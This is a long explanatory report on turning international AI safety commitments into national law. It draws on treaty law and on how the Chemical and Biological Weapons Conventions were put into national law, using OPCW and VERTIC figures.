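# Turning international AI safety commitments into enforceable national law

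## How an international promise becomes national law

Since 2019, governments and technology companies have made international promises about the safety of artificial intelligence, most at summits or through international organisations and one in a treaty. Hardly any of these promises are legally binding. Even the treaty can bind only the states that join it, and what a company must do will still depend on the laws each of those states passes. Lawyers call turning an international promise into national law implementation, or domestication. The implementation gap is the difference between what a state has promised abroad and what its own law requires and enforces.

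Suppose a government at a summit endorses a pledge by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. One developer then releases a model without the tests. Which court could act, and under what law?

No court could punish a company for skipping a safety test on the basis of a summit pledge alone. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, and here no state has broken a commitment. A national judge applies national law, which does not include a summit text. If the company told its customers that it had run the tests, a consumer-protection statute may cover the false statement, but a company that had told them nothing would probably win such a case. To punish the missing test itself, a court needs a law that requires the test, and in practice an agency also has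 to notice that the test was not run.

### Treaties and political commitments

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the rules for treaties between states. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Whether a document is a treaty therefore depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves, so even an "accord" or a "declaration" can be one.

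An international promise that is not legally binding is a political commitment. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that clarifies and drafts international law, has been working to define this category. Its drafting committee defined a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law (Fife, 2026, *Non-legally binding international agreements*). The committee added "under international law" to the definition it had received because such an agreement can still have binding effects under a participant's national law. It also excluded private entities, so a pledge that only companies sign is neither a treaty nor a non-binding agreement in the Commission's sense, even if government ministers support it.

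The older AI texts are political commitments by states. *What Does AI Success Look Like* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reviews documents from several international bodies, including a 2019 recommendation from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a 2021 recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. The OECD's 38 members and eight other states support the first, and 193 states support the second. Neither is legally binding, despite the near-universal support for UNESCO's. Both address governments, although UNESCO's also offers companies some ethical guidance.

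The AI promises that later sections take up are these:

- May 2024: the Seoul commitments, by frontier developers. Political commitment.
- September 2024: the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, by states and the European Union. Treaty.
- September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by AI companies. Political commitment.
- November 2026: the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, by states and companies. Political commitment.
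- No date yet: proposed treaties to limit advanced AI. Drafts, which would become treaties only if states agreed to them.

### From signature to entry into force

Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to its terms. Under Article 12 of the Vienna Convention, signature alone is binding only if the treaty provides for that or the negotiators otherwise intended it. In other cases, Article 18 requires the signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government can remain a signatory indefinitely without joining the treaty.

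After signing a treaty, a state consents to be bound by ratifying it, normally by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty. In many countries parliament must vote first, and the government may lose that vote, lose office before it, or never ask for it. A state may also ratify with a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular clauses for that state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A state can therefore be listed as a party even though it has opted out of a clause that other states cared about.

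The treaty then has to enter into force, which is when it becomes binding. Large treaties commonly require a minimum number of ratifications first. If the negotiators set no rule, Article 24 requires every negotiating state to consent, so one reluctant government can delay the treaty for the rest. Under Article 28, a treaty does not cover acts that took place before it bound the state concerned, unless the parties intended otherwise. It would ordinarily not apply to a safety test that a developer skipped the year before the treaty became binding on that state.

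The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how long these stages can take. It opened for signature in September 2024, and Golpayegani and colleagues count 18 countries and the European Union among those that signed. As of March 2026, none had ratified it.

### Monist and dualist states

Once a treaty is in force for a state, the state owes the treaty's duties to the other parties. Whether its national courts can use the treaty is a separate question that depends on the state's constitution. Constitutions are usually classified as monist or dualist.

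The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, distinguishes dualist from monist legal systems in its *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001). In a dualist system, international law governs conduct among states, and a treaty has no effect inside a country until the state adopts measures of its own. In a monist system, national and international law form a single whole, and the treaty prevails where it conflicts with a national rule.

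Britain is dualist, which means that its courts, like those in most of the Commonwealth, do not enforce a treaty until legislation has implemented it (Vazquez 2012, *Chief Justices Marshall and Roberts and the Non-Self-Execution of Treaties*). If Britain ratified a treaty requiring states to license the largest AI training runs, an unlicensed run in London would stay lawful until Parliament passed an act implementing the treaty. The Netherlands is monist. Its parliament normally approves a treaty before ratification, and the treaty's self-executing provisions then become part of Dutch law without a further act.

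A provision is self-executing if courts can apply it directly. Under the definition in *Self-executing rules*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), this requires the provision to be precise enough to provide a remedy in a given case. For example, a treaty clause might give anyone refused a loan by an automated system the right to have a human review the refusal within thirty days. A judge can apply that clause by ordering the bank to carry out the review if the applicant asked for one and thirty days have passed without it. If the clause said only that each state "shall take appropriate measures" to make lending systems fair, a judge could not tell from it what the bank had to do.

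The difference between monist and dualist states matters less for AI safety than it seems to, because a typical safety treaty places duties on states. It requires each state to prohibit an activity, license it, or admit inspectors. A duty to prohibit an activity doesn't create a crime, because it doesn't specify who commits the offence or what the sentence is. A duty to license it doesn't issue any licences or set their conditions, and a duty to admit inspectors doesn't give any official the right to enter a company's data centre. When a monist state ratifies the treaty, these duties become part of its law, but it still has no law it can enforce against a private firm unless its statutes already cover the activity.

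The OPCW reached much the same conclusion for chemical weapons. In its survey, it accepted that a monist state with a suitable penal code and customs rules might need no new law, but it found that most jurisdictions need specific legislation to establish the prohibitions and penalties and apply both to acts abroad. For fifteen other topics, including licensing and inspection, it allowed that states might not need specific legislation if their legal systems guarantee the same effect by other means. US courts can apply some treaties directly, but according to Vazquez, treaties that require the state to criminalise conduct or spend money need an act of Congress.

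A state's formal classification as monist or dualist also appears to be a poor guide to how its judges behave. *Domestic Application of Treaties* (Sloss, 2011) examines treaty provisions that govern relations between a state and private persons. Courts in some countries protect private rights under these provisions and push the state to comply, while courts in others tend to under-enforce them. The paper found no significant correlation between these habits and the state's classification.

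An EU regulation, such as the AI Act that entered into force in August 2024, binds companies in every member state without any national implementing act, and private persons can rely on it in ordinary courts. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that no other instrument of international law works this way. EU regulations have this effect because the member states have given the Union power to legislate. No AI summit has that power, and a new treaty would have to create it.

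### From statute to penalty

Everywhere else, a parliament has to pass implementing legislation. For the chemical weapons treaty, the OPCW found that states had passed single comprehensive acts, added chapters to existing weapons or chemicals rules, amended a series of older laws, or incorporated the whole treaty text into a statute. Incorporating the text looks the most faithful but may well be the weakest method, because a clause about what each state party shall do is no more useful to a prosecutor in a statute than in the treaty. A parliament can also pass only part of the legislation it needs, or none.

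Acts rarely contain technical detail, so a checklist for legislators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) includes a legal basis for regulations, the secondary rules that a ministry issues to make an act concrete. For AI, the obvious candidate for such regulations is the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Changing a threshold written into the act requires a new act, but if parliament leaves the figure to a minister, the act may have no effect until the minister sets one.

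Someone must then run the system. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each member to set up or designate a National Authority to carry out the treaty at home and deal with the treaty body, but lets the state decide how to structure it. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) says the office needs money, staff and knowledge to be effective, yet a state can formally meet its duty by providing only a name and an address. The framework also advises giving the office a legal basis before the implementing law exists, so that it can steer the bill through. This suggests that a bill can easily end up with no one to push it.

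Inspection fails in less visible ways. The OPCW framework's questions for states include whether customs officers have the legal power to enforce the rules on transfers, and whether the chemical industry has enough incentive to give the authority the information it needs. Because a regime based on firms' own declarations depends on how well those declarations can be checked, the framework recommends comparing them with information from other sources and requiring plants to keep the supporting records. An agency overseeing AI developers would need similar checks and records for training runs and test results, and the statute would have to provide for them.

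The last step is to set penalties. The OPCW expects every member's laws, at a minimum, to penalize violations, including those the state's nationals commit abroad. The rule for violations abroad covers only natural persons, not companies. This limit may be acceptable for chemical weapons, since a prosecutor can go after the chemist. If an AI treaty copied it, a company could train a forbidden model in another country without facing any penalty at home.

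It is also hard for outsiders to tell how far a given state has progressed through this sequence. The OPCW (2025) relies on states to report their own progress, and in its latest reporting round some reported less complete laws than they had in earlier years. When officials followed up, some of these states amended their answers. The organisation attributed the discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping in national administrations.

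### Articles 26 and 27 of the Vienna Convention

A state that ratifies a treaty but fails to pass the laws needed to carry it out is still bound under international law. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform it, so a government cannot excuse itself by saying that parliament rejected the bill. The only exception, in Article 46, concerns a state's internal rules on who has the power to conclude treaties.

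Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. This rule is strong between states but does very little inside them, because only states are parties. A state may still lack the statute needed to enforce the treaty at home. Without one, a person harmed by an untested model has no claim under the treaty unless it has a self-executing clause that covers her and her courts apply such clauses. The developer never owed her the treaty duty, and her own state owed it to other states. For the same reason, the state cannot prosecute the developer for violating the treaty's requirements unless it has made doing so an offence in national law.

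The International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)* (2012) traces how a treaty promise about torture became national law in Senegal. Senegal ratified the UN Convention against Torture in August 1986. The treaty obliges each party to give its courts jurisdiction over torture suspects on its territory, wherever the crime took place. Hissène Habré, president of Chad from 1982 to 1990, was living in Dakar when seven Chadians and an association of victims filed a complaint against him there in January 2000. An investigating judge indicted him within days. In July the Court of Appeal annulled the proceedings because Senegal's code of criminal procedure did not let its courts try foreigners for crimes against foreigners abroad, and in March 2001 the Court of Cassation agreed. In 2007, some twenty years after ratifying the treaty,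 Senegal passed a law allowing such trials.

The victims could not take Senegal to the International Court of Justice, but Belgium could, and it did so in 2009. A clause in the torture convention lets a party bring a dispute to the Court if negotiation fails and the two states cannot agree on arbitration within six months. Without the clause, Belgium would have had to rely on the two states' general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, which many other states have never made. The Court held that every party has a legal interest in the others' compliance, so Belgium did not have to show special injury. In July 2012 the Court found Senegal in breach, citing Article 27 and rejecting the cost of a trial as an excuse.

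Senegal's new statute came after the acts in question, so in 2010 a West African regional court ordered the country to respect the principle that criminal law does not apply retroactively. A parliament that waits for an AI accident before it legislates should expect a defendant to raise the same objection. Besides passing a statute, a state must exercise the jurisdiction it has given its courts, starting with an inquiry into the facts, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012* (2012). The authorities in Dakar received another complaint against Habré in 2008, when the new law was in place, and again opened no inquiry.

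## The Chemical Weapons Convention's detailed duty to legislate

Few treaties specify what their members must legislate in as much detail as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its treaty body, the OPCW, has reported on the results every year for well over a decade. The Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 parties. By July 2025, 130 parties had reported having all the laws that the OPCW treats as the minimum. The other 63 had reported having only some of these laws or none.

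### What Article VII requires

Article I of the Convention forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article VII obliges each party to impose the same rules at home, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Its main duties are these:

- Paragraph 1(a): prohibit people and companies on the state's territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from doing what the treaty forbids to states, and enact penal law for the purpose.
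- Paragraph 1(b): permit no such activity in any place under the state's control.
- Paragraph 1(c): extend the penal law to the state's own nationals, wherever they act.
- Paragraph 2: cooperate with other parties and give them legal assistance.
- Paragraph 3: give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment.
- Paragraph 4: designate or establish a National Authority.
- Paragraph 5: inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures adopted.

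Article VII sets no deadline and leaves the form of the law to each state.

A bill that meets these duties is longer than the list suggests. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, a checklist for legislators, sets each prohibition next to the treaty clause it comes from, down to the ban on using riot control agents as a method of warfare. Some prohibitions depend on three lists of chemicals, called schedules, in an annex to the treaty. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with hardly any use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent VX and the toxin ricin. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more commercial uses. For example, a national law has to stop anyone from transferring a Schedule 1 chemical to a country outside the treaty, so customs officers need to know which chemicals are on that list.

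The nationality clause also takes some drafting. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own criminal law, so its bill could not simply refer to "nationals". According to a brief for Hong Kong's Legislative Council, the bill extended the ban to acts abroad by Chinese nationals who are permanent residents of Hong Kong.

### The seven initial measures and the count

The parties considered the OPCW's criteria for tracking national laws obsolete and ineffective, and replaced them in 2013. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists the new criteria as seven "initial measures". A state's law must define the treaty's terms, control toxic and scheduled chemicals and require reports of their import and export, prohibit the forbidden activities, penalise violations, apply the penalties to nationals abroad, give ministries a legal basis for regulations, and establish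 a National Authority. These measures are the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no chemical plants that it must declare to the OPCW. States with such plants must take additional measures, including licensing Schedule 1 facilities and giving inspectors access.

Even the definitions can be hard to assess. Some states put their chemical weapons offences in a general penal code, where a treaty's definitions do not fit easily. Others have a rule that the terms in any treaty have the same meaning in national law. Where a state has neither the definitions nor such a rule, OPCW officials ask the government how it understands the terms and then decide how to classify the state, so a "complete" rating involves some judgement.

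For the latest count, the OPCW sent every member forms on 17 March 2025, and 136 had replied by 31 July. It generally kept the status from earlier reports for members that had not replied. The table below combines its figures with those from two earlier editions, OPCW (2021) and OPCW (2024).

| Number of states | 2013 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 107 | 118 | 128 | 130 |
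| Some initial measures | 35 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| No law reported | 47 | 35 | 29 | 27 |
| Total | 189 | 193 | 193 | 193 |

The count relies on states' own reports, some of them old. The OPCW includes Kiribati, Niue, the Comoros and Lesotho among the complete states, although they last updated their reports between 2010 and 2012, before the seven measures existed. The OPCW also can't always check a report against the law itself, because 166 states have reported legislation but only 159 have submitted the text of any of it. The count is least certain for the bottom row of states. Only nine of those 27 answered the 2025 request, so a few of them may have laws that the OPCW doesn't know about.

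Between 2013 and 2025, the number of states with complete legislation rose by 23, or a little under two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 would take about 33 years, until 2058. This illustrates how slow the process is, but it is not a forecast. The pace has been uneven, with 11 more states completing their legislation in the eight years to 2021 and then ten in three years. At the slower pace, the remaining states would take 46 years, and at the faster pace, 19. They are also likely to be harder cases than the states that have already legislated, and the last few may never do so.

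A rise in the number of states with complete legislation doesn't always mean that a parliament has passed a new law. The two states added in 2025 were the Philippines and Samoa, both of which the OPCW had listed a year earlier as having partial laws and a draft under consideration. The OPCW changed their status after considering their latest submissions and reviewing what it knew of their legal frameworks, but it did not say whether either had passed a new act.

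However, the totals slightly understate progress among the older members. Syria, Angola, Myanmar and the State of Palestine have joined since the 2013 count, and none of them has complete legislation. Among the 189 earlier members, the number without complete laws fell from 82 to 59.

### Which laws are missing

The gap varies widely by type of measure. The figures below are for July 2025 and count only states that reported the measure in full.

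| Measure | States | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| National Authority | 192 | All parties |
| Ban on chemical weapons | 153 | All parties |
| Penalties for breaking that ban | 150 | All parties |
| Legal basis for regulations | 142 | All parties |
| Prohibitions specific to scheduled chemicals | 140 | All parties |
| Reporting of Schedule 1 imports and exports | 136 | All parties |
| Penal law covering nationals abroad | 132 | All parties |
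| Protection of confidential information | 127 | Parties with declarable plants |
| Inspectors' access and powers | 118 | Parties with declarable plants |
| Licensing of Schedule 1 facilities | 114 | Parties with declarable plants |

Every state except Somalia has a National Authority. This is the easiest measure to report because a government can designate an existing office without parliament's approval.

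The row on penalties is probably the most important. At least 20 of the 63 states that the OPCW counts as incomplete have reported full penalties for breaking the basic ban, so the figure of 63 overstates the number of places where a chemical weapons attack would fall outside the criminal law the treaty requires. That leaves 43 states that have not reported full penalties, though some of them have partial ones.

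The extension to nationals abroad is one of the least common measures among those every party must adopt. Only 132 states have reported it in full, and 130 of them have reported all the other measures too. It has also spread slowly, from 122 states in 2013, while the number reporting a legal basis for regulations has risen from 95 to 142. Part of the difference may be that legislators can copy a clause on regulations from almost any other act, whereas many legal systems allow jurisdiction over crimes committed abroad only for a short list of offences.

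The last three rows need more care. A state with no declarable plant does not have to legislate for inspectors' access, so comparing the 118 laws on access with the 192 National Authorities exaggerates the gap. Some states without such plants have passed these laws anyway, while some with plants have reported none. The totals are also inconsistent. The OPCW puts 126 states in the category with at least one additional measure, yet it shows 127 with full confidentiality rules, which are one of those measures, and 159 with full rules for initial declarations of plants. These figures are good enough to show that inspection and licensing law is much less common than a basic ban, but not to establish how many states are in breach.

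### The Schedule 1 amendment

The Convention has a quick way to change its schedules as chemistry advances. Under Article XV, a technical change to the schedules does not need ratification. Once the parties have approved it, the OPCW's Director-General notifies every member, and the change binds all of them 180 days later. A state's treaty obligations are therefore updated automatically, even if it does nothing.

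The parties used this procedure after attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned people in 2018 with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on any of the schedules. On 27 November 2019 the parties' annual Conference adopted two decisions that added Novichok agents and a group of toxic carbamates to Schedule 1. The Director-General sent the notice on 10 December, and the change entered into force for every party on 7 June 2020, just over six months after the vote.

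National law has taken far longer. By 31 July 2025, more than five years after the change became binding, it had taken effect in the law of 82 states, which had either amended their rules or not needed to. Another 12 were amending theirs. The OPCW grouped the remaining 99 together as states that had either not acted or not told it whether they had. Progress has nearly stopped, as the change had already taken effect in 80 states a year earlier.

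Many of the states that fell behind had started with good legislation. All 23 parties in Eastern Europe had complete initial measures, but the new entries had taken effect in only 12 of them. The entries had taken effect in 21 of the 29 parties in the group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. Across all regions, at least 36 states with complete laws were in the group of 99.

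How a law refers to the lists matters here. The OPCW's lawyers reviewed national frameworks and found at least four methods:

- The act itself contains a copy of the schedules. A change then normally needs an amending act, unless the original act lets a minister replace the list. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* act has its own schedule of chemicals and precursors.
- Regulations or administrative directives contain the copy. A ministry can change it without parliament, but somebody in the ministry has to do so.
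- A national control list of chemicals or dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, includes the scheduled chemicals. The agency in charge of the list has to add the new entries, which may happen quickly if it revises the list regularly for other reasons.
- The law refers directly to the schedules in the treaty's annex. No one has to copy anything.

Only the last method can keep the law current automatically, and only if the reference covers later versions of the annex. A court may read a bare reference to "the schedules" as the schedules on the day the act was passed, especially in a criminal case, where a defendant is entitled to know what the law forbids. Kiribati's act addresses this by defining the Convention to include the annexes and any amendments that are, or will become, binding on the country. The Novichok entries should therefore have become part of its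 law in June 2020 without any action by its parliament. Kiribati may still be among the 99 states listed as pending, because it last reported to the OPCW in 2010.

The drawback of self-updating references is that they let an international conference change the content of a national criminal law, and some constitutions do not allow parliament to hand over that power. The drafters of an AI statute that relied on an internationally agreed compute threshold would face the same choice.

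An outdated list does limited damage in the case of chemical weapons, because the Convention's main definition does not depend on the schedules. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and held in amounts that fit that purpose. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that can also be synthesised and is not on any of the schedules. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as using a chemical weapon, whatever the chemical's origin.

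A state that has copied this definition into its law can prosecute a Novichok attack even if its list dates from 1997. By July 2025, 148 states had reported copying the definition of "chemical weapons" in full. But licences, import controls and reporting duties depend on the lists. In a country with an old list, a laboratory might be able to make a small amount of a Novichok agent without the licence it would need for VX.

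### Why drafts stall

Of the 27 states with no reported law, all but Eritrea and Papua New Guinea have told the OPCW that a draft exists. But a draft can remain unpassed for many years. The entry recording Equatorial Guinea's draft was last updated in 2007. The Gambia, the Niger and Somalia recently reported that they had abandoned their old drafts and would start again.

The OPCW gives several reasons. Some governments have more pressing problems. After elections, officials have to explain the treaty again to new politicians. Ministries disagree about the bill or don't know what their part in it is. In several countries, the staff handling the draft have left and the office has kept poor records, and a few countries have no lawyers with the expertise to write it. Coordination is sometimes so weak that the National Authority doesn't know what the law is, because other ministries pass relevant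 rules without informing it. Some governments have told the OPCW that they have no overview of their own legislation on chemical weapons.

These explanations come largely from the governments concerned, which have an obvious reason to report a shortage of staff rather than a lack of interest. They are still plausible for Somalia or Haiti, but less convincing for Andorra, Iceland and San Marino, rich European states that have only partial laws after more than 20 years of membership, and in some cases more than 25. Even the OPCW describes this group's difficulty as one of priorities. The money laundering and ozone regimes, which most states did enact, make it easier to judge whether lack of capacity or lack of incentive does more to hold states back.

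### The 2003 action plan and legal assistance

The parties noticed early that many of them lacked the necessary laws. By October 2003, six years after the treaty entered into force, about 60% of parties had reported on their laws and about a third had legislation in all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). That month the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003).

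India and Iran threatened to block consensus on the plan of action at the start of the session, according to an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. The American ambassador and the Spanish diplomat in charge of the text negotiated with both delegations, and they agreed on wording that made it "imperative" for members to meet their obligations. In the plan, the Conference asked states to finish legislating by its November 2005 session. At that session, it had to adopt another decision, the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action* (2005), reaffirming the duty to legislate.

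The plan missed its target, but it may have helped. The share of parties with complete laws rose from about a third in 2003 to 57% in 2013, then only to 67% over the next twelve years. The comparison is rough because the criteria changed in 2013. The early gains may also have come from states that were going to legislate anyway, and from 2004 the UN Security Council was pressing every state to pass similar laws.

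Since then the OPCW has relied mostly on helping states write their laws. It published sample provisions in its *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), then in a version for the initial measures under the same title (2014). Both carry a notice that the provisions are illustrations, not model clauses to copy into a bill, though a ministry without specialist lawyers would probably prefer clauses it could copy.

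The OPCW also reviews draft laws clause by clause, and did so for six states in the year to July 2025. It held longer joint sessions with two of them, Namibia and Sao Tome and Principe. Both moved from "no legislation" to "some" in that year's count, although each still had a draft pending. The assistance may therefore have identified existing laws more than it produced new ones.

Other programmes address the politics of passing a bill. In July 2025 a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, visited the OPCW's headquarters to review their bill and left with a timetable for passing it. At a conference for 23 African states in April 2025, delegates practised arguing for legislation in role-play exercises, some of which involved prosecutions. Under a mentoring scheme, officials from experienced National Authorities exchange visits with officials from those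 that need support. The latest pairs were India with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala. The OPCW (2026) has since put this scheme and the obstacles to comprehensive legislation on the agenda of another regional meeting.

There is some evidence that direct contact works. After a workshop for Pacific states, two sent the OPCW drafts for review, and five reported on their laws for the first time in at least five years. The OPCW says its closer contact with the region contributed to Samoa's later update. In Africa, however, the number of states with complete legislation was 25 in both 2024 and 2025, though a conference held in April was unlikely to have changed any laws by July.

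In *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a joint statement by non-governmental organisations, Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) argue that tailored and sustained assistance is among the most effective ways to speed up national implementation. Three of the four people who prepared the statement work for VERTIC, a group that helps states draft such laws, and the statement also asks governments to fund such assistance. Their claim may still be right, but neither they nor the OPCW compare states that received help with similar states that did not. Governments that ask for a legal review may be the ones that were already about to legislate.

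### States with little chemical industry

Tuvalu and Tonga have reported no implementing law. This may not matter much, because the chemical industry is concentrated in a minority of countries. The OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council that the organisation carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025. Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities and 130 were at plants that make chemicals outside the schedules. If national law were meant only to supervise factories, good statutes in a few dozen countries would achieve most of that purpose.

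The initial measures are the minimum even for states without declarable plants, because a person can buy, store or ship toxic chemicals in a country that makes none. Without an implementing act, prosecutors could still charge a poisoner with murder, but they would have more trouble charging someone who had only collected the ingredients or arranged a shipment through the local port. If one of the country's nationals took part in an attack abroad and then came home, its courts could find that they had no jurisdiction, as Senegal's did in the case of Hissène Habré.

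National law also matters because the OPCW has little power to investigate crimes. The Conference has instructed it to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but has given it no such standing task anywhere else. The Director-General told the Council that Article VII requires every party to be able to conduct its own investigations of alleged use. A state whose law contains no chemical weapons offence would find that hard to do.

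Some of the states without complete laws do have a significant chemical industry. Trinidad and Tobago, a party since 1997, is a major exporter of ammonia and methanol. In July 2026 its foreign minister opened a regional meeting of National Authorities in Port of Spain. In *Opening Remarks by the Honourable Minister of Foreign and CARICOM Affairs* (2026), the minister said that the foreign ministry is acting as the National Authority until parliament passes the law that would formally establish one. The minister also said the country had consistently met its responsibilities under the Convention and promised that the legislation would remain a priority.

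Frontier AI developers are based in far fewer countries than chemical plants are. An AI treaty could therefore achieve much of its purpose through a handful of national laws, even if a count like the OPCW's showed that few member states had legislated. This would hold only while developers could not easily move their training runs to a country without such a law.

A complete set of laws can also fail to restrain anyone. Sudan has reported all seven initial measures. In March 2026 the Director-General called the allegations of chemical weapons use in its civil war a serious concern. But he said no party had made a sufficiently substantiated request for further action, and his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. Sudan's penal law applies to everyone on its territory, but in a civil war its prosecutors may be unable to reach the suspects or may be under their authority.

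## The Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans weapons made from microbes and toxins. Like the chemical treaty, it obliges each party to apply the ban to people and companies at home. But it does so in a single sentence, and it created no organisation to check compliance. Most states belong to both treaties, so comparing the laws they passed under each gives some idea, though not a clean test, of what a detailed clause and a treaty body achieve.

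### What Article IV leaves open

Article IV requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to ban and prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological weapons in its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Pearson and Sims (1998), in *National Implementation Measures*, point out that the article does not contain the word "legislation". A government may review its existing laws and decide that they already meet the duty.

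The article does not list measures, cover nationals who act abroad, or require a National Authority. Parties do not have to report which laws they have passed. The treaty has no inspectors, and no official body counts the states that have legislated.

The Convention also leaves its main terms undefined. A guide to national implementation by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2023) explains that the ban depends on purpose, as the chemical treaty's main definition does. The ban covers microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a new pathogen falls under it without an amendment. The risk is that a parliament writes a narrower definition into national law.

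Neither Article I, which contains the ban, nor Article IV mentions the use of biological weapons. The parties have since affirmed at several Review Conferences that use violates Article I. A parliament that copied only the treaty's listed acts into its penal code would still have left out use.

The parties tried to make up for the missing reporting duty with requests. In 1980 they invited each other to send the texts of their laws to a UN office. In 1991 researchers could not find out how many had done so, because the UN had mislaid the file in New York. Pearson and Sims put the likely number at five. Also in 1991, the parties added a form to the reports they exchange annually, with twelve yes-or-no questions about their laws, regulations and other measures. By June 1992 fewer than twenty states had responded to it, including those that only ticked a box to say they had nothing to declare.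 The United States sent thirty pages, while Britain ticked "yes" to every question.

Some governments acted without prompting. France banned biological weapons by statute in June 1972, twelve years before it joined the treaty. Belgium took from 1972 to 1978 to pass its law, and the United States from 1973 to 1989. In Russia, President Boris Yeltsin issued an implementing decree in April 1992, 17 years after the treaty began to bind the Soviet Union. Willing states legislated despite the treaty's vague clause, but the vagueness made the others hard to identify, and the clause made no one responsible for pursuing them.

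In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol to add verification. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks stopped. Their failure probably affected national law too. Richard Guthrie's *National implementation at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025), a report from the treaty's meetings, sets out an argument for routine visits by international inspectors. A state that expects visits has a reason to keep its declarations accurate, which it can hardly do without working rules for its own laboratories. Without visits, it has less incentive to maintain those rules.

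### What outsiders have counted

The convention has no treaty body to count national implementing laws, so VERTIC, a London group that helps states draft them, surveyed the legislation of 141 states. VERTIC (2012) gave the parties the resulting figures, which were current as of 22 November 2012. The table shows how many of these states had each measure.

| Measure | Africa (46 states) | Asia (40) | Eastern Europe (15) | Latin America and Caribbean (31) | Western and other (9) | All (141) |
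|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a biological weapon | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 15 (11%) |
| Penalty for developing one | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 34 (24%) |
| Penalty for producing one | 6 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 7 | 51 (36%) |
| Penalty for stockpiling them | 3 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 34 (24%) |
| Penalty for using one | 6 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 47 (33%) |
| Permits for work with dangerous agents | 6 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 6 | 42 (30%) |
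| Permits for exporting and importing them | 17 | 25 | 13 | 24 | 7 | 86 (61%) |
| Rules and penalties on physical security of facilities | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 (4%) |

After 37 years, two-thirds of the states surveyed had no specific penalty for using a biological weapon. A year later, the OPCW found that 57% of parties to the chemical treaty had complete laws, a much more demanding standard than having a penalty for use.

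The survey probably makes the gap look somewhat wider than it was, because VERTIC had covered only nine Western states, and that group has 29 members in the chemical treaty. Even if all 20 or so of the missing states had penalised use, the share would have risen from 33% to about 42%, which is still low. Copying the treaty's verbs can also leave use unpenalised, as the nine Western states show. Eight of them penalised stockpiling, but only four penalised use.

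VERTIC worked from the text of national laws, whereas the OPCW starts from government reports. Reading the laws guards against a ministry that overstates its progress, but it is slow and can miss an unpublished decree. It also requires judgement about whether a general offence, such as poisoning or terrorism, covers the prohibited conduct.

These percentages are 14 years old and may no longer be accurate. In November 2016, VERTIC published a larger analysis that assessed 131 parties and 15 other states against 95 criteria. According to UNODA's summary, civil law states had mostly put the offences in their penal codes, while common law states had mostly passed separate acts. Others had put them in firearms and explosives laws or in terrorism laws. Some had covered chemical and biological weapons in one statute, often because they had neglected the biological treaty until the newer chemical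 treaty required a bill. In those cases, the chemical treaty's detailed clause may have led to biological weapons law as well. The OPCW reported that by 2017, 153 of the chemical treaty's 192 parties had some kind of chemical weapons legislation.

The most recent source is a public database that VERTIC runs with UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. By mid-2024 it had profiles of 103 countries. *Export Controls over Biological Weapons-Related Materials in Africa* (Drobysz and Walsh, 2024) used the 25 African profiles then complete. It found a licence or similar requirement for exports in 80% of these countries, lists of controlled items in 38%, and a requirement to certify the final user in 8% (two countries).

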